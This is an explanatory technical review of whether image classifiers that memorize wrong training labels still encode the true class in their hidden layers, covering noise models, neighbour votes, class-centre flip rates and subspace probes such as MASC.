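# Internal features that keep the true class after a neural network memorizes a wrong label

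## What it means to memorize a wrong label and still encode the right one

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled pictures to assign a class to any picture. Large training sets usually contain some wrong labels, and a big enough network, trained for long enough, learns those too. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", for example, the network learns to output "dog" for it. But each hidden layer turns the photograph into a list of numbers, and in some networks the training pictures with the most similar lists are mostly cats. A vote among these neighbours gives "cat", even though the network outputs "dog".

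Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that deep networks can fit even randomly shuffled labels, and that networks trained this way do badly on new pictures. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) give two possible explanations in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. Training on wrong labels may reorganize every layer so that nothing inside the network separates the true classes any more. Or some layers may still separate them, but the network fails to turn that information into the right answer. The cat with cat neighbours fits the second explanation.

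### Layers, features and the loss

A classifier of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (pixel values, at the start), combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the new list. The list that a picture produces at a given layer is its features, or representation, at that layer. Features can be used as coordinates, so a layer with 512 units places every picture at a point in a 512-dimensional space, where pictures with similar features are close together. The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, feeds the final classifier, which computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

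Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, most often the cross-entropy:

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σ꜀ y꜀⁽ⁱ⁾ log p꜀⁽ⁱ⁾

Here n is the number of training examples, p꜀⁽ⁱ⁾ is the probability that the network assigns to class c for example i, and y꜀⁽ⁱ⁾ is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. For a single picture, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of its given label. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 1% for the mislabelled cat, the loss is 4.6; at 99% it is 0.01. The true class does not appear in the formula. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues point out in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* that a wrong label affects training through the difference p − y. For the mislabelled cat, this difference pushes the "cat" score down and the "dog" score up until the output agrees with the label, at which point the network has memorized the example.

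The loss also depends only on the output, so it doesn't directly constrain where the hidden layers put the photograph, as long as the final classifier can tell this cat from the others. A network could move the photograph's features in among the dogs, or leave them among the cats with a small difference that the final classifier picks up. Both give the same answer and the same loss, so we can tell them apart only by measuring the features.

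### How experimenters make wrong labels

Wrong labels are common in practice. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 38.5% of the labels are wrong in Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping websites whose labels come from the surrounding text. But checking whether a layer encodes the true class requires knowing that class, so most experimenters start with a carefully labelled dataset, corrupt some of the labels and keep the originals for scoring.

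Ketha and Ramaswamy corrupt a dataset by replacing each label, with probability p, with a class drawn at random from all K classes. They use p as the corruption degree. The draw lands on the true class one time in K, so the expected share of labels that change is p − p/K. At a corruption degree of 40%, this share is 40% − 4% = 36% with ten classes and 39.6% with a hundred. Even at a corruption degree of 100%, a tenth of the labels in a ten-class dataset are expected to remain correct.

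Other experimenters draw replacement labels only from the wrong classes, so "40% noise" means that 40% of the labels are wrong. The two methods give different results at 100% noise, as Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) found in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, using MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they redrew every label from all ten classes, the trained network scored 10.1% on new digits, which is about chance. When they replaced every label with a wrong one, it scored 0.5%, far below chance, but its predictions still carried some information about the true class, because a label that is always wrong rules out one class.

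Uniform noise also leaves the true class as the most common label in its group. At a corruption degree of 80% with ten classes, 28% of the cats still carry the label "cat", while each of the nine wrong labels covers only 8% of them. Taking the most common label in a large group of cats therefore still gives "cat", even though most of the cats are mislabeled. Noise that always turns one class into the same other class loses this property once it passes 50%, so Baygorrea and Gomes keep their version of it (pair-flip noise) below that level.

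### The output gives the right answer first

Networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorize wrong ones. In a 2020 paper that has become a standard illustration of this, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first replaced 40% of the labels at random. A replacement could match the true class, so about 36% of the labels should have been wrong. During training, they tracked whether the network predicted the true class, the wrong given label, or neither for each mislabelled picture. Early on, it predicted the true class for many of these pictures, but later it memorized the wrong labels. Their explanation is that the correctly labelled majority dominates the early updates to the weights. Once the network fits that majority, those examples influence the updates less,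 and the wrong labels dominate.

Baygorrea and Gomes trained a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, on MNIST with 40% of the labels actually wrong. After five epochs (passes through the training set), it predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled digits and had memorized at most 3% of them. It had memorized half by about epoch 20 and 98% by epoch 200. Accuracy on new digits peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and ended at 65.9%. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the true class for 82.8% of the mislabelled digits at epoch 5.

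This network once had features good enough to classify nearly all of its mislabelled examples correctly, and later it gave the wrong label for nearly all of them. The output curve cannot show what happened to those features in between. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) distinguish a further phase, in which the features keep changing after the network fits every label.

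### Instruments for reading a hidden layer

All the methods work on a frozen network. The researcher runs images through it, records the features at some layer, and tries to predict a class from them.

A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) vote finds the k training examples whose features lie closest to those of a given example and takes the majority label among them. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which ignores their lengths. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) take this vote at the penultimate layer and let only correctly labelled examples take part. The vote then shows clearly which true class a mislabelled picture's features lie closest to, but the researcher has to know beforehand which labels are wrong.

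A probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the features. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the largest sum, much as the network's own final classifier does, but with newly fitted weights and at any layer. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could work out the class by itself from features that barely contain it. Two probes that recur in this literature, MASC and VeLPIC, represent each class by a subspace or a single direction. Neighbour votes and linear probes can give different results for the same layer. Distance depends on all the features together, so the strongest differences between pictures determine which pictures are neighbours, whereas a linear probe can put heavy weight on a faint direction. A mislabelled cat could therefore have mostly dogs for neighbours and still be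 recognizable as a cat to a linear probe.

The logit lens is a method for examining language models, which predict the next piece of text. It takes the model's output layer, which normally turns the last hidden layer into a score for every possible next piece, and applies it directly to an earlier layer. The resulting scores show which next piece already ranks highest at that layer. The researcher fits no new parameters, so no labels can leak in from outside. However, the lens misses anything the earlier layer encodes in a form that the output layer cannot use.

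### Three choices that decide what a score means

Suppose a paper reports that a probe on a hidden layer reaches 80% accuracy. The result's relevance to the mislabelled cat depends on which examples the researcher scored the probe on, which labels they trained it on, and whether they also used the scored examples for training.

Many studies test the probe on new pictures. If it beats the network's own output, that is evidence of latent generalization, meaning that the features separate the classes better than the output does. But the network never memorized wrong labels for the test pictures, so this result doesn't show whether the features keep the true class when it does. A layer could separate new cats and dogs well and still group every training cat memorized as a dog with the dogs. Gu and colleagues measured both the network's test accuracy and how often a neighbour vote recovered the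 true class of mislabelled training pictures, and the two diverged. In their widest networks on MNIST with added label noise, the vote gave the true class for nearly 100% of the mislabelled training digits, while test accuracy was 85%. On CIFAR-10, the vote recovered about 60% in wide convolutional networks and 0% in wide ResNet-18s, yet the convolutional networks led by only about 5% in test accuracy.

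Fan and Li (2026) report a similar contrast in *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise and measured whether each mislabelled training picture lay closer to the centre of its given class or of its true class. At the first of four stages in the network, 29.0% lay closer to the given class, and at the last stage 99.7% did. The accuracy of their linear probes on test pictures, averaged over the same four stages, fell from 72.4% to 60.0% as the noise rose from 20% to 80%. From the probe results alone, a reader would conclude that noise does moderate damage and would not know that almost every mislabelled picture lay closer to its given class by the last stage.

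The labels used to fit the probe matter just as much. A probe fitted to the given labels has no more information about the classes than the network had. If it classifies a mislabelled cat as "cat", that is because of how the features are arranged and because "cat" is still the most common label among the cats. A probe fitted to the true labels has information the network lacked, so its success shows only that someone who knows the true labels can find the classes in the features. Ketha and Ramaswamy tried both kinds of probe. At a corruption degree of 100%, where the given labels carry no information, probes fitted to them did no better than the network's own output. With the same kind of network, a probe fitted to the true labels on the last hidden layer reached 95% accuracy on new MNIST digits. Some of that accuracy may not come from training, since digits are easy to tell apart from the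 raw pixels. The result should therefore be compared with the same probe on the input and on an untrained network, and Ketha and Ramaswamy run both controls.

A probe's score can mislead if the probe was trained on the same examples it is scored on. A linear probe with at least as many features as examples can typically fit any labelling, and the early layers of Ketha and Ramaswamy's ResNet-18 have 16,384 features each. If a researcher trains such a probe on the true label of the cat photograph and scores it on the same photograph, a correct answer is weak evidence that the features encode the true class. If the researcher trains it on the given labels instead, the probe may reproduce the "dog" label it was fitted to, which hides a true class that the features do encode. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes for studying hidden layers, avoided networks trained on random labels because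 of similar concerns. Researchers can avoid both errors by fitting the probe on one part of the training set and scoring it on mislabelled examples from another. A neighbour vote only needs to leave out the example's own label, and Gu and colleagues' vote already does this because it excludes all mislabelled examples.

### The recovery rate

The quantity that answers the question about the cat is the recovery rate, the share of memorized mislabelled examples to which a probe or vote assigns the true class. The neighbour score of Gu and colleagues is a recovery rate once the network has memorized all its wrong labels. Few papers report one. A more common figure is the probe's accuracy over the whole training set, measured against the true labels, and this mixes two groups:

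overall accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy on correctly labelled examples + r × recovery rate

where r is the share of labels that are wrong. When r is small, the correctly labelled examples swamp the rest. At a corruption degree of 10% with ten classes, r is 9%, and a probe that recovers nothing at all can still score 91%.

The formula sometimes gives a useful minimum for the recovery rate. At a corruption degree of 40%, Ketha and Ramaswamy report over 90% overall accuracy for a probe on a hidden layer of their MNIST network. With ten classes, 64% of the labels are right, so even a probe that made no mistakes on those examples would need another 26 points from the mislabelled 36%. The recovery rate is therefore at least 26/36, or about 72%. For their convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), where the probe scored about 85%, the minimum is about 58%. These probes were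 trained on the given labels of the same examples they were scored on, which should have biased them towards the wrong answers and makes the minimums harder to dismiss. The formula gives no useful minimum for their network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, because the probe scored about 60% and 60.4% of the labels were already right. The probe could have reached that score without recovering the true class of any mislabelled picture, or by recovering all of them while getting two thirds of the correctly labelled pictures wrong.

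## Nearest neighbours and class centres of memorized examples

Gu and colleagues used their neighbour vote, which counts only correctly labelled pictures, in a study of double descent. In this pattern, test error first falls as networks get wider, then rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the width at which a network can just fit every training label), and then falls again. The researchers suspected that the widest networks do well on new pictures because they keep each mislabelled picture among correctly labelled members of its true class. A new cat picture that resembles a mislabelled one would then have mostly correctly labelled cats around it, so the one wrong label would do little harm.

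Their score P is the share of mislabelled training pictures for which the vote gives the true class. They do not report k, the number of neighbours used in the vote.

### Recovery in narrow and wide networks

They trained three families of networks at many widths, without data augmentation or explicit regularization. The fully connected networks had a single hidden layer of up to 1,000 units and were trained on 4,000 MNIST digits for 4,000 epochs. The five-layer convolutional networks and the ResNet-18s were trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 200 epochs. Gu's master's thesis, *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024), added runs with more label noise for the first two families. The table shows how P changes with width.

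| Network and data | Corruption degree | P in narrower networks | P in the widest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10–20% | around 70% | nearly 100% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 40–60% | fluctuates slightly, then rises | about 90% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | rises to about 60%, then dips | about 60% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 60% | nearly constant | about the same as in narrower networks |
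| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10–20% | rises, then falls | 0% |

Only the last column gives recovery rates, because networks below the interpolation threshold have not memorized all their wrong labels.

Training may contribute little to the MNIST result. A very wide layer with random weights roughly preserves which pictures are most similar to each other, so a mislabelled digit could have much the same neighbours in the hidden layer as in pixel space, where wrong labels have no effect. Gu and colleagues do not report the vote on raw pixels or on an untrained network.

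The convolutional network's 60% is better evidence that training built features which keep the true class, because CIFAR-10 photographs of the same class differ much more in their pixels. It is well above the 10% that guessing would give. Some of the remaining 40% may be pictures that these features would put in the wrong class even with correct labels. Running the same vote on correctly labelled pictures would show how many.

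Gu and colleagues' definition counts every redrawn label as wrong, although a tenth of the redraws should land on the true class. If the score included those pictures and they all passed the vote, a score of 60% would correspond to a recovery rate of about 56% among pictures with labels that were actually wrong. The ResNet-18's score of zero suggests that the calculation left out the correctly labelled pictures.

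For the wide ResNet-18s, Gu and colleagues also found that the vote matched the wrong given label for all the mislabelled pictures. One figure caption in the paper states the opposite, but the main text and Gu's thesis both state that the features lie with the wrong class. The result contradicted the hypothesis that wider networks get better at isolating wrong labels. Gu and colleagues think the ResNet differs because it extracts features better, thanks to its extra convolutional layers and to residual connections that make it easier to train. The two CIFAR-10 families had the same training schedule, so the architecture probably matters, but the experiment did not vary depth and residual connections separately.

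More label noise also makes the score less reliable. At a corruption degree of 60%, fewer than half the training pictures have correct labels and can vote. The nearest eligible neighbour may then be far away, and Gu gives this as the reason the convolutional network's score barely changes with width.

### How mislabelled neighbours change the vote

The true class is easier to recover when only correctly labelled pictures can vote. Suppose training pulls all the cats labelled "dog" into a small clump just outside the main group of cats. The nearest neighbours of any cat in the clump have the same wrong label, so an ordinary vote gives "dog". Gu and colleagues count only the nearest correctly labelled pictures, so their vote gives "cat" however tight the clump is, provided that no other class lies closer than the main group of cats.

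In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) calculate the labels to expect among a picture's neighbours when wrong labels are spread at random. If all the neighbours belong to the picture's true class, a share 1 − p + p/K of them should carry the correct label and a share p/K should carry each wrong one, where p is the corruption degree and K is the number of classes. With ten classes and a corruption degree of 40%, a picture of a cat should have 64% of its neighbours labelled "cat" and 4% labelled "dog". An ordinary vote would therefore still pick "cat" unless wrong labels clumped around the picture enough to close that gap.

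Now suppose that a share a of the mislabelled cat's neighbours carry the label "dog" because training moved them together with it, while the rest are a random sample of cats. The expected shares of the vote are

"cat": 0.64(1 − a)

"dog": a + 0.04(1 − a)

These are equal when 0.60(1 − a) = a, which gives a = 0.375. The cat loses the expected vote once more than 37.5% of its neighbours are companions with the same wrong label, even though every neighbour is really a cat. For any number of classes, this threshold is (1 − p)/(2 − p), where p is the corruption degree. It falls from 44% at a corruption degree of 20% to 29% at 60% and 17% at 80%. Gu and colleagues' vote has no such threshold in this example, because it excludes all the companions and every remaining voter is a correctly labelled cat.

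The result is different if the photograph moves in among real dogs. If its neighbours are a mixture of cats and dogs, with label noise spread randomly through both groups, an ordinary vote and a vote among correctly labelled pictures both change from "cat" to "dog" when dogs make up half the neighbours. Restricting the vote to correctly labelled pictures helps only against other mislabelled pictures. The ResNet-18's score of zero is therefore stronger evidence than the fully connected network's score of nearly 100%. The zero means that correctly labelled members of the wrong class dominated the neighbourhood, while the high score could occur even if the mislabelled digits formed tight clumps that an ordinary vote would get wrong.

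A real vote can also go wrong before the tipping point, because a small set of neighbours may be unrepresentative. Drory and colleagues account for this by adding up the probabilities of all the label combinations in which the correct label wins. At a = 0.3, for example, "cat" is expected to get 45% of the vote and "dog" 33%. If each neighbour's label is an independent draw, "dog" ties with or beats "cat" in about 40% of votes among 10 neighbours, but in only about 0.1% among 500.

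A large k also limits the effect of a clump of examples that share a wrong label. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so about 200 cats would be labelled "dog" at a corruption degree of 40%. If those cats clumped together, they could make up all of a picture's nearest neighbours when k is 50, but only about 40% of them when k is 500.

Drory and colleagues show that the location of wrong labels can matter as much as their number. They changed 20% of the MNIST training labels in two ways. When they spread the changes at random, a convolutional network classified nearly 100% of new digits correctly. When they changed all the labels in concentrated groups of similar digits, accuracy fell to about 80%. They tested only new digits, but the result suggests that memorized ones may also be at risk, because random noise could become concentrated inside the network if training pulls together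 pictures that share a wrong label.

### Neighbour votes as a filter for wrong labels

In practice nobody knows beforehand which labels are wrong, so a useful vote has to include all the given labels. In 1972 Wilson proposed a rule that discards any training example whose label disagrees with the vote of its three nearest neighbours. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020) applied this idea to neural networks in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*. They trained a preliminary network and found each example's nearest neighbours in the space of the network's logits, the class scores that the final layer computes before the softmax. They then removed the examples whose labels disagreed with their neighbours' vote and trained a new network on the rest. The vote used k = 50 neighbours for small tabular datasets and k = 500 for images.

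In one set of experiments by Bahri and colleagues, 5% of the training examples had trusted labels and the rest had uniform label noise at levels from 0 to 100%. They scored each method by the area under its curve of test error against noise level, where lower is better. Compared with training on all the data, filtering reduced this area from 2.75 to 0.40 on MNIST and from 6.74 to 5.03 on CIFAR-10. It did not help on CIFAR-100, where the area was 9.57 with filtering and 9.29 without. The filter also did worse on CIFAR-10 when the wrong labels followed a fixed mapping from one class to another, because mislabelled neighbours then tend to share the same wrong label.

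Bahri and colleagues also prove a guarantee for two classes. With high probability, and away from the boundary between the classes, the vote of the k nearest neighbours disagrees with a label exactly when that label is not the most probable one for the example. This holds only if k lies within a range whose upper limit depends on the smallest distance between any two mislabelled examples, raised to the power of the dimension of the space. In ten dimensions, halving that distance can divide the largest allowed k by 1,024. The theorem treats the space as fixed, but a network trained on wrong labels may itself bring mislabelled examples closer together, which would weaken the guarantee by lowering the upper limit on k.

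Bahri and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels their preliminary networks had memorized, and some may not have memorized them fully. They trained the MNIST networks for 20 epochs, by which point Baygorrea and Gomes's somewhat larger MNIST network had memorized only about half its wrong labels. When trusted labels were available, Bahri and colleagues also trained a preliminary network on only the trusted examples, and used it instead of the one trained on all the data if it did better on held-out trusted examples. At high noise levels, the features may therefore have come from a network that was not trained on the wrong labels.

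Because the filter uses logits, the network is even less likely to have fully memorized the wrong labels in the cases where the filter worked well. Once a network has memorized a picture of a cat as "dog", it scores "dog" highest for that picture, as it does for other training pictures labelled "dog". Those pictures are then likely to be the cat picture's nearest neighbours, so the filter would keep the wrong label. The results show that a partly trained network can help to find wrong labels, but they do not include a recovery rate for memorized examples.

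Fan and Li use neighbours differently in TRACE, their method for training with wrong labels. They measure how much a picture's pattern of similarities to other pictures changes from one layer to the next. On CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, they compared pictures with similar losses and found that those whose similarities changed less were more likely to have correct labels. The difference was greatest where the loss gave little evidence that the label was right. However, removing this measure from a version of TRACE lowered its best test accuracy only slightly, from 76.89% to 76.51%.

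### Which class centre a mislabelled picture is closer to

Fan and Li based the method on measurements of where mislabelled pictures lie at each stage of a network. They average the features of all pictures in a group to get its centre, and count a mislabelled picture as flipped at a given layer if

‖h − μ_given(given label)‖ < ‖h − μ_true(true class)‖

Here h is the picture's feature vector, μ_given is the mean feature vector of all pictures with the same given label, and μ_true is the mean over all pictures that really belong to the same class. For the cat labelled "dog", we compare the centre of everything labelled "dog" with the centre of all real cats, including mislabelled ones.

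In ResNet-18 with 50% label noise, the flip rate rose across the four stages from 29.0% to 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.3% to 98.9% on CIFAR-100. The final rate was also at least 98.9% on both datasets in two larger ResNets, a wide ResNet and a DenseNet. Most of these networks had similar rates on versions of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators, so the effect does not depend on the wrong labels being random.

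MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, was an exception. Its flip rate at the last stage was only 20.9% on CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, although it reached 82.6% on CIFAR-100. With human labels on CIFAR-10, the rate was 58.4% when 9% of the labels were wrong and 39.6% when 40.2% were wrong. One possible reason is that MobileNetV2 fitted fewer of the wrong labels, but Fan and Li don't report how many mislabelled pictures any of these networks had memorized, so their results can't confirm or rule this out.

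In MobileNetV2 too, probe accuracy on new pictures is a poor guide to what happens to the mislabelled ones. With 50% noise on CIFAR-10, linear probes averaged 64.6% accuracy over the four stages of MobileNetV2, compared with 68.3% for ResNet-34 and 68.8% for ResNet-50. Yet most of MobileNetV2's mislabelled pictures stayed closer to their true class, while at least 99.7% of those in the two ResNets had flipped to the wrong class by the last stage.

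Within a single architecture, probe accuracy falls as noise increases. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it fell from 42.8% at 20% noise to 28.5% at 80%, a slightly larger drop than on CIFAR-10.

Fan and Li also measured how much wrong labels affect the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, at different layers. They computed the gradient on the same pictures with true labels and with noisy labels, then divided the size of the difference between the two by the size of the true-label gradient. As noise rose from 20% to 80% on CIFAR-10, this ratio increased from 1.57 to 2.05 at the first stage of ResNet-18 and from 1.83 to 3.83 at the last, so wrong labels changed the gradient more in the later layers. This pattern did not hold for ResNet-50 on the human-labelled set with 9% errors, where the ratio was slightly lower at the last stage than at the first.

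Over the same range of noise, the features also became less like those of a network trained on true labels. The average similarity across the four stages, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement of pictures, fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them fell from 0.58 to 0.29. Neither measure separates mislabelled pictures from the rest.

Fan and Li also tried replacing stages of a noise-trained network with the same stages from a network trained on true labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, test accuracy fell by 48.8 points when they replaced the first stage and by 44.6 when they replaced the last. The smaller drop for the last stage fits the idea that most of the damage is in that stage, but it is weak evidence because the stages came from separately trained networks and may not have worked together.

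### What a flip can miss

The flip rate depends on two centres computed from different label sets, which affects the result even if training has not moved any picture's features. Suppose the features still group by true class and the ten class centres are equally far apart. At 50% noise, half the pictures labelled "dog" are real dogs and the other half come evenly from the other nine classes. Their average lies between the centre of the real dogs and the centre of all the classes. This average is 24% closer to the cat centre than the centre of the real dogs is.

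A cat with somewhat unusual features can therefore count as flipped without having moved towards the dogs. Some of the 29.0% at the first stage, where classes overlap heavily, may be such pictures. Applying the same two sets of labels to the features of a network trained on true labels would show how many of them to expect.

Late in training, the mixing affects the centre of the true class. Features with the same label tend to gather tightly around one point at this stage, a pattern called neural collapse. If the mislabelled pictures join the clusters of their given labels, half the real cats end up in the "cat" cluster and the rest are spread over the other nine. The average of all the real cats then falls between the clusters. A cat in the "dog" cluster counts as flipped if it is closer to the centre of that cluster than to this average, so we would expect a flip rate near 100% once the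 network has sorted its features by given label.

This sorting does not necessarily erase the true class. Suppose every mislabelled picture in the "dog" cluster lies a tenth of the way from the cluster's centre to the centre of its true class. All of these pictures count as flipped, and a neighbour vote may label them all "dog". But the cats are displaced towards the cat centre and the trucks towards the truck centre. If the random scatter within the cluster is small compared with these displacements, a linear probe fitted to the true labels could still separate the cats from the trucks.

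## Probes on the hidden layers of image classifiers

Alain and Bengio used linear probes and found that the classes become easier to separate from one layer to the next. They deliberately left out networks that had fitted random labels, because "the probe measurements would be entirely meaningless" for them. Ketha and Ramaswamy interpret this as a concern that a probe fitted to the same random labels would overfit and just learn them too.

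A probe fitted to entirely random labels can't learn the true class from them. But at a corruption degree of 80%, "cat" is still the most common label for pictures of cats, so a probe that pools many pictures could pick up the true class. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a probe of this kind, the Minimum Angle Subspace Classifier (MASC).

### How MASC works

MASC represents each class by a subspace, which is a flat region through the origin of the feature space, such as a line or a plane. Ketha and Ramaswamy fit it to one layer of a frozen network as follows:

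1. Run every training picture through the network and record its feature vector x at the chosen layer.
2. Group the vectors by label. Depending on the experiment, these are the given labels or the true ones.
3. Add the negative, −x, of every vector to its group. Each group then has an average of zero, so the subspace in the next step passes through the origin.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to each group. PCA finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the vectors vary along them. Keep the top directions until they account for 99% of the variation.
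5. To classify a picture, project its feature vector onto each class's subspace, measure the angle between the vector and its projection, and pick the class with the smallest angle.

If p₁, …, pₘ are the directions kept for a class, each of length 1, the angle θ satisfies

cos²θ = [(x·p₁)² + … + (x·pₘ)²] / ‖x‖²

The right-hand side is the share of the vector's squared length that lies inside the class's subspace. If this share is 90% for "cat" and 85% for "dog", MASC picks "cat".

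Unlike a probe trained on a loss, MASC is not adjusted to reduce its errors on the labels, so it is not directly trained to reproduce each wrong label. The 99% threshold is adjustable, and smaller subspaces, even a single direction per class, often gave better accuracy on new images in several layers of the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST.

### Accuracy on new pictures

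Ketha and Ramaswamy tested eight combinations of network and dataset. Their fully connected network has four hidden layers, with 128, 512, 2,048 and 2,048 units. Their convolutional network has six convolutional layers, then three fully connected layers of 250 units. They also trained a ResNet-18 and AlexNet, an older convolutional network with about 39 million weights. They trained AlexNet on two datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. They trained each network until it fitted 99–100% of the given labels or reached 500 epochs, and averaged the results over three runs.

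The table shows the results with MASC fitted to the given labels. Each cell gives the percentage correct at a corruption degree of 40%, then at 80%.

| Network and data | Network's output, new pictures | MASC, new pictures | MASC, mislabelled training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 73.3 / 32.1 | 96.5 / 83.4 | 38.7 / 7.8 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 69.4 / 28.3 | 95.2 / 85.2 | 91.3 / 72.1 |
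| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 61.4 / 25.6 | 81.9 / 73.9 | 79.2 / 66.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.5 / 20.0 | 62.0 / 43.9 | not reported |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 46.2 / 18.3 | 49.0 / 29.3 | 11.5 / 5.5 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 40.4 / 19.7 | 50.2 / 32.4 | 2.8 / 0.2 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.5 / 3.4 | 31.4 / 5.0 | 0.4 / 0.1 |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 5.4 / 0.7 | 8.4 / 0.8 | 4.0 / 0.4 |

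On new pictures, MASC was more accurate than the network's output in at least one layer in every case between 20% and 80% corruption, except for ResNet-18 at 20%. For example, with the fully connected network trained on MNIST at 80% corruption, MASC classified over 80% of new digits correctly. The network's own accuracy was 32.1% in the results table and 34% in the text.

Ketha and Ramaswamy report this improvement as 159.93% in their summary. This is a relative gain, the 51.3 extra points divided by the network's 32.1% accuracy, and relative gains look large when the network's accuracy is low. AlexNet's 45% relative gain on CIFAR-100 at the same corruption degree is only 1.5 points, on a task where random guessing would be 1% accurate.

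They also chose the best layer using the same test pictures on which they report its accuracy. With 10,000 test pictures, accuracy varies by about half a point by chance, so choosing the best of several layers could explain a gain of 0.1 points, like AlexNet's on Tiny ImageNet at 80% corruption, but not a gain of 51 points. Someone with only noisy data would need some correctly labelled pictures to find the best layer.

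In the most striking case, the fully connected network trained on MNIST with 80% label corruption, stopping the training early would have worked better than MASC. The network's output reached a peak accuracy of over 90% on new digits during training. MASC later recovered much of that accuracy, but not all of it.

Fitting MASC to the true labels raised its accuracy further. At 80% corruption, it reached 95.8% on MNIST with the fully connected network, 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, 65.8% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 15.0% with AlexNet on CIFAR-100. The same networks trained entirely on correct labels scored 97.9%, 90.7%, 80.0% and 36.8%, respectively. At 100% corruption, MASC still scored 69% on Fashion-MNIST, although the network's output was at chance, but only 4% with AlexNet on CIFAR-100.

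### Recovery of the mislabelled training pictures

The last column of the table shows how many wrong training labels MASC corrected, which is more directly relevant to the question about the cat labelled "dog". Ketha and Ramaswamy counted these corrections when they used MASC to relabel the training set for a later experiment. They chose the layer by its accuracy on a fifth of the test set, so it should usually be the same layer as in the previous column, or one that does about as well on new pictures.

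In the convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST with 40% label corruption, MASC gave the true class for 79.2% of the mislabelled pictures, close to its 81.9% on new pictures. It gave the true class for 91.9% of the correctly labelled training pictures. The wrong labels therefore had a modest effect on MASC's accuracy at this layer.

The network may not have memorized a few of those mislabelled pictures, because it fitted only 97.9% of its given labels. Even if every label it failed to fit was wrong, the recovery rate among the memorized pictures would be at least 78%. The same calculation gives at least 62% at a corruption degree of 80%. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the minimums are 91% and 70%.

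The results for the fully connected network on MNIST are very different. It has the best-known gain on new digits at 80% corruption, yet at that level MASC recovered the true class of only 7.8% of the mislabelled training digits. At 40% corruption, MASC recovered the true class of about 96.5% of new digits and 38.7% of mislabelled ones. So a layer can separate new pictures by true class very well even when the same probe gives the wrong answer for most of the pictures the network memorized.

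The recovery rate depends heavily on the layer. The minimum of 72% calculated earlier, from MASC's overall accuracy on the true training labels, applies to the 512-unit layer. The 38.7% comes from the layer that did best on held-out test digits, probably one of the later, 2,048-unit layers. Someone who chooses a layer for its accuracy on new pictures can therefore miss the one where the true class of mislabelled pictures is easiest to recover.

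The training algorithm may matter too. In an appendix, Ketha and Ramaswamy report that at 60% corruption, true-label accuracy at the 512-unit layer is about 85% after training with SGD and 70% with Adam, two standard ways of updating the weights. These figures imply recovery rates of at least 72% and 44%. But elsewhere in the same appendix they write that SGD does worse, so it is uncertain which algorithm gives higher accuracy.

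For the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the direct count of 79.2% is well above the minimum of 58%. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, the overall accuracy of about 60% gave no useful minimum. The direct count was 0.4%, so nearly all of that accuracy came from the correctly labelled pictures.

But AlexNet's 0.4% may reflect the probe more than the features. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training pictures per class, while AlexNet's largest layers have 4,096 units. The feature vectors for a class can therefore all lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, and MASC keeps enough directions to cover 99% of their variation. The features of a cat picture labelled "dog" would then lie almost entirely inside the "dog" subspace because MASC used them to build it. Fitting MASC to the true labels gives a recovery rate of 99.3% on the same network, but the same problem applies, so neither figure shows whether the features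 keep the true class.

This problem is much smaller for the convolutional networks, where each class has about 6,000 pictures for 576 features, so one picture has little influence on its class's subspace. It may explain part of the low recovery in the fully connected network's 2,048-unit layers, where each class has only about three pictures per feature. Scoring MASC on mislabelled pictures left out of its fitting would show how much of the low recovery it explains.

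### Linear and quadratic probes

Ketha and Ramaswamy prove in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) that MASC is a quadratic classifier. For any one picture, ‖x‖ is the same for every class, so MASC picks the class with the largest (x·p₁)² + … + (x·pₘ)². This score contains squares and products of features, so the boundaries between classes are generally curved. The network's final classifier uses only weighted sums of features, so its boundaries are flat. High accuracy from MASC could therefore come from information that the final classifier could not use directly.

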